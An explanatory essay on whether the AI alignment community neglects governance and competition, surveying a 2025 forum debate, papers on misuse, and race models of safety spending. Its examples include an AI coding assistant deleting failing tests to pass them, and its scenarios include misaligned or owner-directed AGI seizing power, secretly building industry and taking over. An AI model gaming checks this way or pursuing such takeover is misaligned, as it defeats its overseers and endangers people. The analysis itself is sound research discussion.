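# Does the AI alignment community neglect governance and competitive pressure?

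## The dispute and what each side claims

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many researchers in the field work on one part of this, alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers and users intend. Critics often say that these researchers treat alignment as the whole of AI safety and pay too little attention to laws, institutions and the race between the companies that build the systems. Many of the researchers reject this, some with irritation. The two sides tend to repeat the same arguments, partly because the criticism combines several claims and partly because each side means different people by "the community".

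*Technical alignment* is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals and intentions of the people who build or use them. For example, a programmer might ask an AI coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, and the assistant might satisfy the literal request by deleting the tests that fail, when she wanted it to fix the bug. Alignment researchers try to work out why that happens and how to train a system that does what she wanted. *Governance* means the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that determine who builds AI, under what conditions, and with what checks. One example is a law requiring a company to let outside inspectors test a model before release.

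*Competitive pressure* is the incentive of a company or a state to spend less on safety because a rival may get ahead. For example, a company that planned eight weeks of safety tests might cut them to two after learning that a competitor will launch in three. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, but one illustration is a single system that could do the jobs of an accountant, a patent lawyer and a software engineer as well as the people it replaced. Most of the dispute concerns AGI and the *frontier companies*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models and hope to build it.

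### The exchange of March 2025

On 23 March 2025, Stephen Casper (2025), a computer scientist who works on AI safety, posted the essay *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* on LessWrong, a public online forum where much of the alignment community debates. He wrote that AI safety research agendas commonly revolve around technical alignment, which he found puzzling given the ways AI might actually cause a catastrophe. Some disasters could result from complex interactions across society, with no identifiable culprit. Others could come from malicious or reckless people whose AI works exactly as they want. In his view, alignment would be enough only if systemic effects caused no catastrophe and whoever controlled the AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. He added that progress on alignment might make things worse by speeding up AI development and making misuse more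 effective. He concluded that the community's core priorities should be government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters.

Casper also offered two explanations for the imbalance. The first is that the community has always been full of people trained to solve well-posed technical problems, who tend to look for problems of that kind. The second is that the leading AI companies, which acknowledge catastrophic risk, benefit from describing it mostly as an alignment problem. Their proposed solution is to build and align very powerful AI themselves, which could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions. The first explanation seems plausible. The second is a reason to be suspicious of the companies' framing, but that framing could still be correct.

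Steven Byrnes, who works mainly on technical alignment, disputed the premise of Casper's essay in the comments. He wrote that alignment researchers do not generally believe that solving the technical problem is sufficient for safe and beneficial AGI. He often raises the non-technical obstacles in public himself, as does Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent most of its history on technical alignment. Byrnes said that practically every alignment researcher he could think of was talking about governance and competitive races to the bottom "all the time these days". He asked whom Casper was arguing against and offered one candidate, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, joking that he would happily expel Amodei from the community so that his generalisation would hold.

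He also objected to the tone of Casper's essay. He thought someone who believes that alignment and other work are both necessary should encourage the people doing alignment while recruiting more people for the rest. He read the essay as a call to do governance instead of alignment, as though time spent on one were taken from the other.

Casper answered that he would not put words in anyone's mouth, but that large portions of the community "act this way", including most people who work on scalable alignment, interpretability and deception. Scalable alignment is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or extensive for people to check directly. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal workings. Deception researchers study whether a model is misleading its overseers, and how they could tell.

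Byrnes thought this made matters worse. If "the AI safety community" means the people who work on scalable alignment, interpretability and deception, and the evidence against them is that they work on those topics and not on governance or outreach, then the charge is true by definition. He also cited actions that counted against the charge, chiefly MIRI's move from technical alignment to governance, and offered what he said were guesses about how funders and career advisers divide their effort.

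Byrnes has the stronger argument on circularity, at least against the test as Casper stated it. A neurologist's focus on brains does not show that she thinks hearts are unimportant. But even if alignment researchers are defined by their occupation, the test could be repaired by looking at how they vote and donate, which employers they are willing to work for, what they advise students to do, and whether they would publicly support a law that bound their own company. If they acted in all those respects as though institutions did not matter, the charge would have substance. Casper offered no such evidence in the thread.

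Another commenter offered a little evidence against the claim that technical researchers neglect governance. This person does technical safety research because that is where their skills let them contribute most. They broadly agree with Casper's picture of the problem, and they direct almost all of their donations at making AI governance go well. Their "not very confident" impression was that most technical safety researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco are in a similar position. One self-report from someone who chose to join the argument cannot establish how common this is, but it does show that a person's job can be a poor guide to their view of the whole problem.

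Eric Neyman fits the same pattern as that commenter. He works at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research. In a personal capacity, he has urged AI safety donors to support the campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI. Neyman estimated that money given to the campaign at the right moment did about 25 times as much good as money given to standard AI safety charities. Even if the estimate is wrong, publishing it suggests that he doesn't think alignment research is all that matters.

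In his last reply to Byrnes, Casper narrowed his criticism to "the frontier companies and allies", whose focus on alignment he considered out of proportion to its usefulness. He wrote that if this made the essay's audience small, that was perhaps a good sign, and that he was not saying alignment solutions should not exist. This is a much narrower criticism than one aimed at most people who study interpretability. It also brings him closer to Byrnes, though neither man said so, because the only name Byrnes had offered was that of the head of a frontier company.

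### Who counts as the community

Behind the exchange lies a disagreement about membership, and neither man settled it. Byrnes draws the border by concern. When he wanted to show that belief in the sufficiency of alignment is untypical, he listed the people who reject it:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy;
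- most staff at Open Philanthropy, at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, at the Alignment Research Center and at the British government's AI Security Institute;
- most self-described rationalists and effective altruists, the two social movements out of which much of the field grew;
- most people at Anthropic and DeepMind, "and maybe even OpenAI", with "alignment" in their job title.

He was reporting an impression, not a count. Still, the circle is wide and includes many people who do no technical research.

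In the thread, Casper defines the community by occupation, first as three technical research areas and then as the frontier companies and their allies. Under this kind of definition, a researcher who decides governance is more urgent and moves into it is no longer counted, so the community will look technical however many people leave. MIRI's change of direction would not count either. Byrnes's definition has the opposite bias. It is loose enough to exclude an awkward case such as Amodei, as he jokingly concedes, and the community will always look sensible about institutions if counterexamples can be removed from it.

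Byrnes's and Casper's claims both cover the alignment staff of frontier companies, but even there the two may not contradict each other. Byrnes was talking about what those employees believe, while the final version of Casper's claim is about what their employers emphasise. A company can publicly present catastrophic risk as mainly an alignment problem while many of its alignment researchers think binding laws are necessary.

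### Other people who make the charge

Casper is not the only critic. *Is AI Alignment Enough?*, a post online by January 2025, opens with the complaint that "virtually everyone" its author sees in AI safety seems to regard alignment work as the key to a safe future. It argues that even if someone solved alignment today, laboratories that did not care about it would still build a dangerous system. It concludes that humanity needs "human alignment", meaning an effective commitment not to build such systems until somebody can prove them safe. The premise comes from Yudkowsky, who thinks that the makers of an aligned AI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. This casts some doubt on "virtually everyone", since Yudkowsky is the best-known alignment researcher and plainly does not think that aligning one system ends the danger. He could still regard alignment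 as the key, though, because his plan relies on the aligned system to stop the others.

David Krueger, who works in AI alignment, wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the AI safety community had made predictable mistakes by ignoring structural causes of risk, for instance by being too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of competitiveness. Krueger co-wrote one of the research agendas that Casper's essay cites as typical of the focus on alignment, which suggests that a researcher's publications are an imperfect guide to their views. His complaint also differs from Casper's, because he faults the community for misjudging how companies would behave, a mistake people could make even if they discussed competition constantly.

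Other criticism comes from further outside the field. *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, a short preprint, criticises the field for techno-solutionism, the habit of treating social problems as engineering problems, and for neglecting the institutional power that shapes its research agendas. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, published a reflection by its fellow Jeffrey Snover, who argues that people who talk about "AI safety" mistake a component for a system. In his view, safety should be judged for the whole arrangement of people, procedures and machines, of which the model is one part. The critics agree that the field is missing something but disagree about what it is.

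### Three claims that travel together

It helps to split the charge into three.

The *sufficiency claim* is that alignment researchers think solving technical alignment would be enough for safe and beneficial AGI. The *conduct claim* is that, whatever they say, they act as if it were enough. The *neglect claim* is that the field as a whole puts less effort into governance than it should. Casper came nearest to the sufficiency claim in his essay, where he called conflating alignment with safety "a pervasive mistake". When Byrnes pressed him, he moved to the conduct claim. He also made a version of the neglect claim when he said that the companies' focus was out of proportion to its usefulness. Byrnes spent most of his effort on the sufficiency claim, where his case was strongest.

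None of the three claims implies another. Researchers could all believe that alignment would suffice but fear that it will come too late, and so lobby hard for laws to slow development. If enough lawyers and officials joined them, governance would be well staffed. The sufficiency claim would then be true and the other two false. Researchers could also say that institutions are vital, yet take the best-paid job at whichever company is racing hardest and do nothing to support legislation. Their conduct would fit the charge though their stated beliefs would not, and governance might still get all the effort it needs from people with other training.

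The third case is perhaps the most realistic and the easiest to miss. Everyone believes that technical and governance work are both necessary, and technical researchers advocate for regulation and donate to support it. Yet the training programmes produce engineers, the salaries are in engineering, and too few people who understand legislatures join the field. Governance is then neglected even though no individual has done or believed anything foolish. Critics who see the shortage would be wrong to conclude that researchers consider governance unnecessary, and researchers who know that few of their colleagues think this would be wrong to conclude that there is no shortage.

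The claims also require different evidence. Public statements and surveys are relevant to the first, if people answer honestly. Testing the second requires records of what researchers work on when their jobs let them choose. Headcounts and budgets are relevant to the third but cannot settle it alone, because "less than it should" depends on how much good an additional person would do in each kind of work.

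One commenter in the thread comes close to defending the sufficiency claim. They objected that powerful AI, once people could control or align it, would completely change the situation for global coordination and institution-building, since greater intelligence can solve most coordination problems. On this view, today's institutional difficulties will last a few decades at most. But the commenter granted that handing over to such systems is "not purely a technical problem", so they don't fully hold the position that critics describe.

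Byrnes and Casper also disagreed about how hard alignment is, a question separate from all three claims. Byrnes holds that solving alignment is necessary, because otherwise more and more people will be able to profit from creating powerful systems that are indifferent to whether humans live. Casper replied that he did not really accept this, and that he thinks present alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough. If he is right, additional alignment research is worth little, and shifting effort to governance looks attractive even if governance is not especially short of people. Byrnes expects future systems to differ from current ones in ways that make alignment far harder. He told Casper that he should have written two posts, one arguing that alignment is easy, which Byrnes would have disagreed with, and another arguing that governance is in trouble, which Byrnes would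 have agreed with.

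## Would solving alignment be enough?

Even if researchers found a dependable way to make AI systems pursue their operators' goals, either of Casper's two conditions for safety could still fail. One is that systemic effects cause no catastrophe, but thousands of trading systems, each following its own bank's instructions, could together cause a financial collapse. The other is that the people in control are reliably benevolent, but a general could order an obedient system to help him seize the capital.

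Casper's doubts about the second condition come from how technologies spread. Either one coalition monopolises transformative AI, or many groups end up with it. Casper thinks a monopoly is unlikely because global power structures are complex and hard to overthrow. Nuclear weapons could have given one country a form of global control in the 1940s, but no country achieved it. He considers it almost inevitable that, once AI spreads, some frontier developers will be malicious or reckless. Read broadly, the second condition also covers a laboratory that ignores a good alignment method and builds a dangerous system.

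Casper compares this situation with nuclear technology, whose "alignment" problem he calls virtually solved. Reactors make electricity and warheads destroy cities when the people who control them want them to. He is glad that catastrophic power plant failures are very rare. But the danger of nuclear war remains, and more reliable warheads would not remove it, because it comes from relations between the states that own them.

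The comparison with nuclear weapons shows that a technology can do what its users want and still be unsafe. The comparison is less useful for understanding AI, because an AGI might give advice on a treaty or refuse an order, and a warhead can do neither. One commenter also objected that Casper had left out the danger alignment research began with, a system with its own goals, which has no nuclear counterpart. Byrnes agreed that alignment is insufficient but preferred a comparison with virus laboratories. He argued that some people should invent high-security containment and make it cheap while others press laboratories to use it, and that the inventors shouldn't stop because some laboratories still don't use it.

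### Aligned with whom?

Part of the disagreement about whether solving alignment would be enough is over what "alignment" means. On the narrow definition, only the wishes of designers or users count. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make this more precise by treating alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of some group, A. The group might be a company's engineers, everyone who pays for the product, or all of humanity. The system gives no weight to the interests of people outside A, so they have no protection. An AGI that shared the goals of a dictatorship's ministers would count as aligned in this sense, even though the dictator's prisoners would be outside A.

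If A includes every being whose interests matter morally, a system aligned with all of A has no reason to help some members subjugate the rest. The claim that solving alignment is enough then becomes almost true by definition. Some people in the field use "alignment" in roughly this broad sense. In a 2024 forum debate, one commenter argued that an AI must be able to turn a user who would accidentally destroy the world into one who carries out their good intentions. If it can't, the commenter said, its makers have failed at the technical problem, however obedient the system is.

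The broad definition is respectable, but the reply built on it makes the large assumption that whoever builds the AI will align it with everyone. Someone has to decide how to weigh conflicting interests, and someone has to persuade or compel the owners of a very valuable machine not to align it with themselves. Critics call these problems institutional, and the broad definition counts them as part of alignment without solving them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung tentatively add that leading AI companies tend to champion a broad account in the abstract while their techniques do something narrower. They worry that this could mislead people about how much safety the techniques provide.

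One proposed shortcut is for the owner of a system that truly follows instructions to tell it to do the right thing. This requires a system that knows what the right thing is and an owner who gives the instruction and doesn't withdraw it when the results are inconvenient. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, thinks the people in charge of AGI projects are poor candidates for this role because they tend to like power and, by definition, like their own values somewhat better than the aggregate values of humanity.

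Solving alignment in the narrow sense that Casper uses would still leave at least four routes to disaster: misuse by the operators, the spread of obedient AGI to many owners, harm from interactions among many firms, and a slow loss of human influence.

### Misuse by the people in control

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present the danger from operators as one half of a dilemma. They assume an AGI that is much better than people at virtually all intellectual work and powerful enough to dominate humanity. If its goals differ from its designers' goals, it has a reason to take control, because power and resources help with almost any goal. If its goals match its operators' goals, the operators gain a power no human group has ever had. They could seize control covertly, or use the system to manipulate a population into welcoming them as leaders. If several groups had access to it, any one of them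 could try.

Someone who wants to use an AGI to set up a dictatorship needs it to carry out a long plan reliably, which a badly misaligned system would not do. So alignment work that reduces the risk of an AI takeover may raise the risk that the AI's owner uses it to seize power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the dilemma is inescapable, and they describe several ways to soften it. Alignment comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to overthrow humanity without being a dependable tool for somebody who wants to. Alignment can also be *static*, matching the operators' goals today, or *dynamic*, adjusting as those goals change. A would-be tyrant whose plans change along the way would want dynamic alignment. But static alignment can turn into misalignment as the operators' goals change, and partial alignment could leave a system both prone to take over and controllable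 enough for one catastrophic misuse.

Current methods illustrate the trade-off. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to train the first. The usual aim is a helpful, honest and harmless system. Only harmlessness directly opposes misuse, but users get round it with cleverly written requests, and a small amount of further training can overwrite it. Another technique, representation engineering, changes the patterns of activity inside a model to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power. The opposite change makes it more dishonest. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that their method of replacing the human raters with an AI would also make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

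How much this matters depends on what access people have. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to trick it, but retraining it requires more access, and altering its internal activity requires having the model itself. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can retrain the model or alter its internal activity, just as its designers can. A thief who steals the weights can do the same.

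One good reply is that an aligned AGI could itself prevent misuse. If it had the goal of resisting misuse and were far more capable than the people attempting it, it would usually succeed, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung grant. But developers would have to want such a system, and they have both commercial and safety reasons not to. Customers want an assistant that does what they ask. Many safety researchers want *corrigibility*, meaning that people can correct or redirect a system after building it. Corrigibility seems the most awkward point in the argument for someone who thinks alignment is enough, because the feature that guards against the designers' mistakes also allows whoever takes over from them to redirect the system towards a catastrophe.

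There is less direct evidence of catastrophic misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies in which some people planned a biological attack with only the internet and others also had a language model. Neither study found a significant difference in how viable the plans were. They cite later evaluations, from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, as signs that models were becoming useful for such work. Their argument about AGI relies mainly on what AGI could do by definition, and they call the conclusion "necessarily speculative".

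They are more confident about measures that avoid the trade-off. Slowing a race between developers, requiring outside assessments before release, and making companies liable for harm could all reduce the risk of misuse without raising the risk of AI takeover, and vice versa. They take this as a substantial, though not conclusive, reason to put more weight on governance than on narrow technical work. Some technical work also avoids the trade-off, such as making a model's behaviour stable under attack, and some policies don't, such as heavy government funding for present alignment techniques. Governance also has limits, because laws will have little effect on a hostile system strong enough to overpower society once somebody has released it.

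### Is any alignment research safe in itself?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued more generally in 2024 that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help humanity. Researchers would like to find one so that they needn't worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics, but in his view the safety of an idea depends on the human environment it enters. An AI that obeys its user can help the user build an unsafe AGI. Interpretability tools help developers improve a model faster, and may intensify a race. An honest AI will truthfully answer questions from someone building something dangerous.

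Critch also rejected sorting research into work that makes people safer and work that brings AGI sooner. When researchers get better at making AI do what people want, companies almost immediately use that ability to ship products and build better tools for their own engineers, so advances in alignment almost always shorten the time to AGI. Critch did not think this was necessarily bad. If AGI came late, after companies had built up an enormous surplus of computing power, it might make a sudden jump in capability that an earlier arrival would have avoided. He advised researchers to form an explicit picture of who will use their results, and for what.

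The best reply accepts nearly all of this. One critic pointed out that research can be worth doing because it helps in expectation, even if some people will misuse it. If disaster is most likely to happen because nobody knows how to give an AI a goal that won't destroy the world, and obedience to the wrong people is a much smaller risk, then research on obedience is worth doing even without a detailed study of its users. That may hold even if the research brings AGI closer. Critch's premises don't establish the relative size of these two risks, so a researcher who accepted every one of his examples could still reasonably go back to work on obedience.

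This is a better defense of alignment research than of the claim that solving alignment would be enough. A bet that is good on average still loses sometimes, and the critic said explicitly that an AI doing what its user wants could destroy the world. The critic would call this successful alignment followed by disaster, which the sufficiency claim rules out.

A second, more ambitious reply is that an AI could research human values and adopt its improving understanding of them as its goal. If those values are objective facts about a species that evolved in a certain way, the research might reach the same answer regardless of who started it or in which society. The commenter who proposed this called the assumptions "rather strong and specific", and conceded that the same technique would ordinarily produce different results in North Korea and North America. Even if the assumptions hold, somebody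 still has to choose to run that system rather than a more obedient one.

Other commenters looked for exceptions to Critch's rule closer to everyday research. One suggested that work which improves safety culture is generally very positive, citing public tests for dangerous abilities and BadLlama, a demonstration of a model with its safeguards removed. Another answered that these projects help because their results are public, and that the same findings, held by a single secretive company, could help it get round a model's safeguards. That answer tends to support Critch, because whether findings are published depends on the people around the research.

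### Obedient AGI in many hands

Also in 2024, Herd wrote about his own fear of what happens after alignment succeeds. He thinks researchers can solve at least the kind of alignment that makes AI obedient, but he wrote that he wasn't sure he wanted to keep helping until he had a clearer idea of the consequences.

His scenario begins with AGIs that take orders from particular people. These are probably easier to build than AGIs that share humanity's values, and they allow their makers to correct mistakes. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first group to own one will have trouble stopping others from building their own. It might have to hack and sabotage rival projects, then watch the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or end in nuclear war, and the owners may not dare to try. So AGIs that can improve themselves spread from a few owners to many. Eventually someone tells theirs to hide,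 build factories, make itself more intelligent and take over.

Every AGI in the story does what its owner says, but Herd still compares the owners' situation to a prisoner's dilemma played once, by a growing number of players. Everyone would do better if all held back, but each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do. An owner who doesn't want to rule the world may still attack, because waiting gives someone worse the chance to rule it.

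Readers saw a tension between the first attack winning and the proliferation Herd describes. If the first attack wins, the first owner can stop the others, so proliferation need never begin. If stopping the others is too hard, attacking first doesn't win either. The answer in the thread was that such an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so decent owners may put it off while the worst owner may not. This resolves the tension, but only by adding an assumption about which owners are willing to kill on a large scale. The argument then depends again on Casper's condition that those in control be benevolent.

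Another reader doubted that attackers would have such an advantage. The closest example they could think of was biotechnology, which did not persuade them that every other field works the same way. If AGIs used for defence can find and block attacks in time, having more owners is much less frightening. Herd replied that an attacker can get around the defences by building up hidden industry underground, or even away from Earth, and returning with weapons the defenders have not foreseen. This part of the scenario is the hardest to assess because neither side has much evidence about the weapons or defences that AGI would invent.

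A third objection is that each owner would have a superhuman adviser, which could explain that a grab for power was likely to end in disaster and that cooperation would leave everyone better off. This works if the owner listens and cooperation really is better for that owner. A ruler about to lose power anyway might prefer a small chance of world domination to none.

States have deterred one another from nuclear war for decades, helped by nonproliferation agreements, but only nine have the weapons. Herd concluded after the discussion that the world might similarly survive a handful of AGIs controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely. Even the optimistic ending to his scenario depends on a treaty. He hopes the first leaders to speak with a superhuman AGI will see the danger, halt further development worldwide, and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to agree.

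### Harm from many firms at once

Critch had described a less dramatic route in 2021. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process carries on much the same whichever agents perform its parts. Critch gives economies and wars as examples. If one baker closes, another sells the bread. This makes the process dependable, but it can also make it dangerous, because replacing one participant doesn't stop it.

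In his main story, companies buy AI management software and gradually automate even their chief executives. The automated companies negotiate faster and produce more, so they trade mostly with one another. Mining, construction and manufacturing firms form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People eventually realise that the web is not serving them, but by then its facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The machines use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines don't.

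Paul Christiano thought Critch had drawn a conclusion about aligned machines from a story about misaligned ones. He argued that a company's shareholders don't want it to maximise production for its own sake, so an aligned AI executive would pursue what they do want and warn the board if the outlook became alarming. If food and oxygen ran short, it would put as much effort into securing them as into securing electricity for its factories. Christiano asked Critch to name the specific decisions by which an aligned company would stop benefiting people.

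Christiano also denied that competition would force companies to abandon their owners. A company that spends a little on human purposes grows more slowly than one that reinvests everything, but he thought the difference would be very small even over cosmological periods. For example, a company growing at 9.9 per cent a year would, after thirty years, still be about 97 per cent of the size of a rival that started at the same size and grew at 10 per cent. He said competition could still do harm through war or insecure property, and that in that case people should discuss treaties to prevent it.

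Critch answered with an example of the kind of decision Christiano had asked for, in which the automated executive obeys its board throughout. At first they meet regularly to correct small departures from what the board members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive warns that its decisions will then fit the members' wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down together, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, which competition law may make difficult.

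This stems from a disagreement about what "aligned" means. In his questions, Christiano treats a system as either aligned or not, whereas Critch treats alignment as a quantity and thinks it is reckless to round a number close to 1 up to 1. He observed that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1 (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them. Regular meetings with the board would stop the errors from compounding, so the calculation adds little to the story about why boards might give up those meetings. Critch agreed with Christiano that supporting humans is a small burden in the long run, but he expects short-sighted companies that care only about power to overtake the others quickly in the early stages.

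Another participant, who also thought the machines in the story were misaligned, suggested that if each AI serves its own user well, the users can ask their AIs to design better methods of cooperation. AIs that don't yet cooperate would have reason to modify themselves to do so if they thought there was even a small chance that the others would too. For this to work, the AIs must be able to trust one another's modifications, and the redesign must come before competition has done its damage.

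The production web story shows that companies could have a working alignment method and still choose, one reasonable-looking step at a time, to use less of it. It does not show that perfectly aligned systems could kill everyone, because Christiano is right that the machines no longer serve their owners by the end, and Critch accepts that their alignment has fallen by then. If "solving alignment" means having the method, the story is evidence that solving it would not be enough. If it means that every system in the world stays aligned, someone still has to explain what keeps them aligned.

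Even perfect loyalty to shareholders would leave out people who own no shares. Christiano's reply is about the relationship between a company and its owners, so it needs a further premise about how the owners treat everyone else.

Critch also thought one more careful thinker would do more good working on bargaining and joint governance than on alignment. Companies worth trillions of dollars already want AI that does what they ask, so he expected them to keep working on alignment. He said he would change his mind if they stopped.

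### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a related danger, gradual disempowerment, which does not require any AI to seize power. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise it, competition and coordination failures lead people to hand more and more control to AI, until the systems that run society no longer respond to human feedback.

A government that raises most of its money by taxing workers, for example, has a practical reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did nearly all the work, the money would come from the owners of the machines, and the workers' main remaining protection would be their votes and the government's good will. AI could also replace soldiers, whose refusal to fire on a crowd has sometimes ended a regime. People could lose this leverage even if each replacement were lawful, popular and profitable, and each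 AI did its job just as its employer wished.

The natural objection, which Christiano makes in his replies to Critch, is that AIs truly on people's side will notice the loss of influence and help to reverse it before it becomes permanent. For example, a parliament with excellent AI advisers could tax the machines and keep the vote meaningful. But this works only if people have such advisers and still have enough power to act on their advice. Someone with no job, no shares and a vote that counts for little may understand the situation perfectly and be unable to change it.

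Another objection is that gradual disempowerment, though a real mechanism, may never have time to happen. A commenter on Herd's scenario found a peaceful handover through AI's growing economic influence more plausible than a war between human owners, but thought superintelligence would probably make people irrelevant sooner and without their consent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly argue that how a society is organised has little influence on a sudden takeover by a vastly superior machine, but a great deal on one that proceeds through that society's institutions. Technical alignment is therefore less plausible as a complete solution the slower one expects the change to be.

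### Could aligned AI repair the institutions?

One reply to all four routes comes from the commenter on Casper's essay who expected greater intelligence to solve most coordination problems within a few decades. The commenter argued that the internet and the spread of democracy have already forced governments to change how they operate, and that systems much smarter than people will do so again.

Casper suspected that the argument relied on a small regime taking over the world. He thought this was unlikely, and that the idea was a convenient excuse for harmful actions. The commenter denied relying on it, and said that smarter people and systems could cooperate honestly, probably with less harm than past methods of solving such problems had caused.

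Many agreements fail because neither side can check what the other is doing, or because the talks are too complicated for the negotiators. Forethought, a research organisation, expects near-term AI to make it much easier for groups to find deals that benefit everyone and to hold each other to account. A reader of its newsletter went further, arguing that an intermediary trusted by both sides would make possible kinds of deals that nobody now attempts. For example, two rival states might let an AI inspect their laboratories and report only whether each had kept its word. The reader also thought people underrated the risks of such systems.

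Intelligence alone does not remove a conflict of interest. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, intelligent players have the same reason to betray each other as unintelligent ones. They escape by changing the game, usually through enforcement, verification or the prospect of meeting again. AI might help with each of these, but only if whoever controls it wants that help. A government that expects to win the AI race may prefer an AI that helps it win to one that helps negotiate a fair settlement. A reply to the forum post *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?* argues that coordination problems may be the last to be solved, if they ever are, because people have already tried very hard to solve them for a long time.

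The commenter's argument is much stronger with another premise, stated in a comment on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*. If the owner of the aligned system also has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overrule everyone else, alignment is basically enough to secure whatever else the owner wants, because there would be no rivals to bargain with. This is probably the most coherent version of the sufficiency claim, and it makes the result depend entirely on what the owner wants. Casper rejects the premise because he thinks a global monopoly is unlikely, and Herd expects the first owners to hesitate. Someone who accepts the premise has a strong reason to care which company or government gains that advantage first, and who can overrule its leaders.

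Without such an advantage, aligned AI has to become good enough to improve institutions some time before AI becomes dangerous enough to overwhelm them. In another forum debate, a commenter guessed that large institutions could hardly change in less than three years, even with AI's help. If the gap is shorter than that, today's institutions will face the most dangerous systems largely unchanged.

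## How competition affects whether safety methods are used

An alignment method protects people only if the companies that build AI use it, and competitive pressure may lead them not to. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this problem since at least 2013. The models are relevant to the argument between Casper and Byrnes because researchers can use them to calculate how the value of a technical advance changes when five companies are racing instead of two.

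### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

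A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 therefore scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5, and the world then faces an 80 per cent chance of disaster. The larger the maximum capability m, the more skill matters compared with taking fewer precautions. If m is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than 3 points on average, while dropping every precaution adds only 1 point to a team's score. If m is 1, the weakest possible team ties with the strongest when it takes no precautions and the strongest takes them all.

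A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. When e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Each race it takes from a rival in this way is worth s × e, because the AI succeeds with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. The gain is therefore εse/m. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made disaster more likely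 by ε, which costs it ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = m/(ne)

or full safety, s = 1, if the right-hand side is 1 or more.

With m and e both equal to 1, two teams choose safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent, although the people in the teams are no more reckless and know just as much about safety. If all five teams took full precautions, each would have an expected payoff of 0.2, compared with 0.04 in equilibrium. But a team that takes full precautions alone mainly makes it more likely that a less careful team wins the race.

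Knowing more about capabilities makes matters worse in this model. If every team knows every capability, the strongest wins, but it has to cut its safety far enough to discourage the team just behind. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. When e is 1, a team leading by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weaker ones take more risk. When m = e = 1, the chance of disaster in either case is two-thirds with two teams and five-sixths with five.

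Armstrong and colleagues thought people could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They were less hopeful about changing m, which depends largely on the technology, but they suggested steering research towards kinds of AI where a team gains little by being reckless. Many alignment researchers say they are trying to do something close to this.

### The alignment tax

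The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry defines an *alignment tax* as the extra cost of making an AI aligned rather than leaving it unaligned. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, Christiano used the term in a 2019 talk about current alignment research and attributed the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano was describing a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent.

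If the alignment tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If it is at its maximum, an aligned system can do nothing useful, and people have to choose between unaligned AI and no AI. In their introduction to the term, markovial and Dakara expect something in between.

A safety method can make an AI system less competitive in several ways. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguished performance, cost and date. An aligned coding assistant might write worse programs than its rivals, need twice as much computing power, or reach customers six months later. A technique that solves one of these problems may leave the others, so a method with no loss of performance could still delay release too long for a company in a hurry.

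Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. People can try to get companies to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. They can also try to reduce it, by making existing methods easier to align or putting more work into methods that are already easy to align. The smaller the tax, the less willpower and coordination it takes for everyone to accept it.

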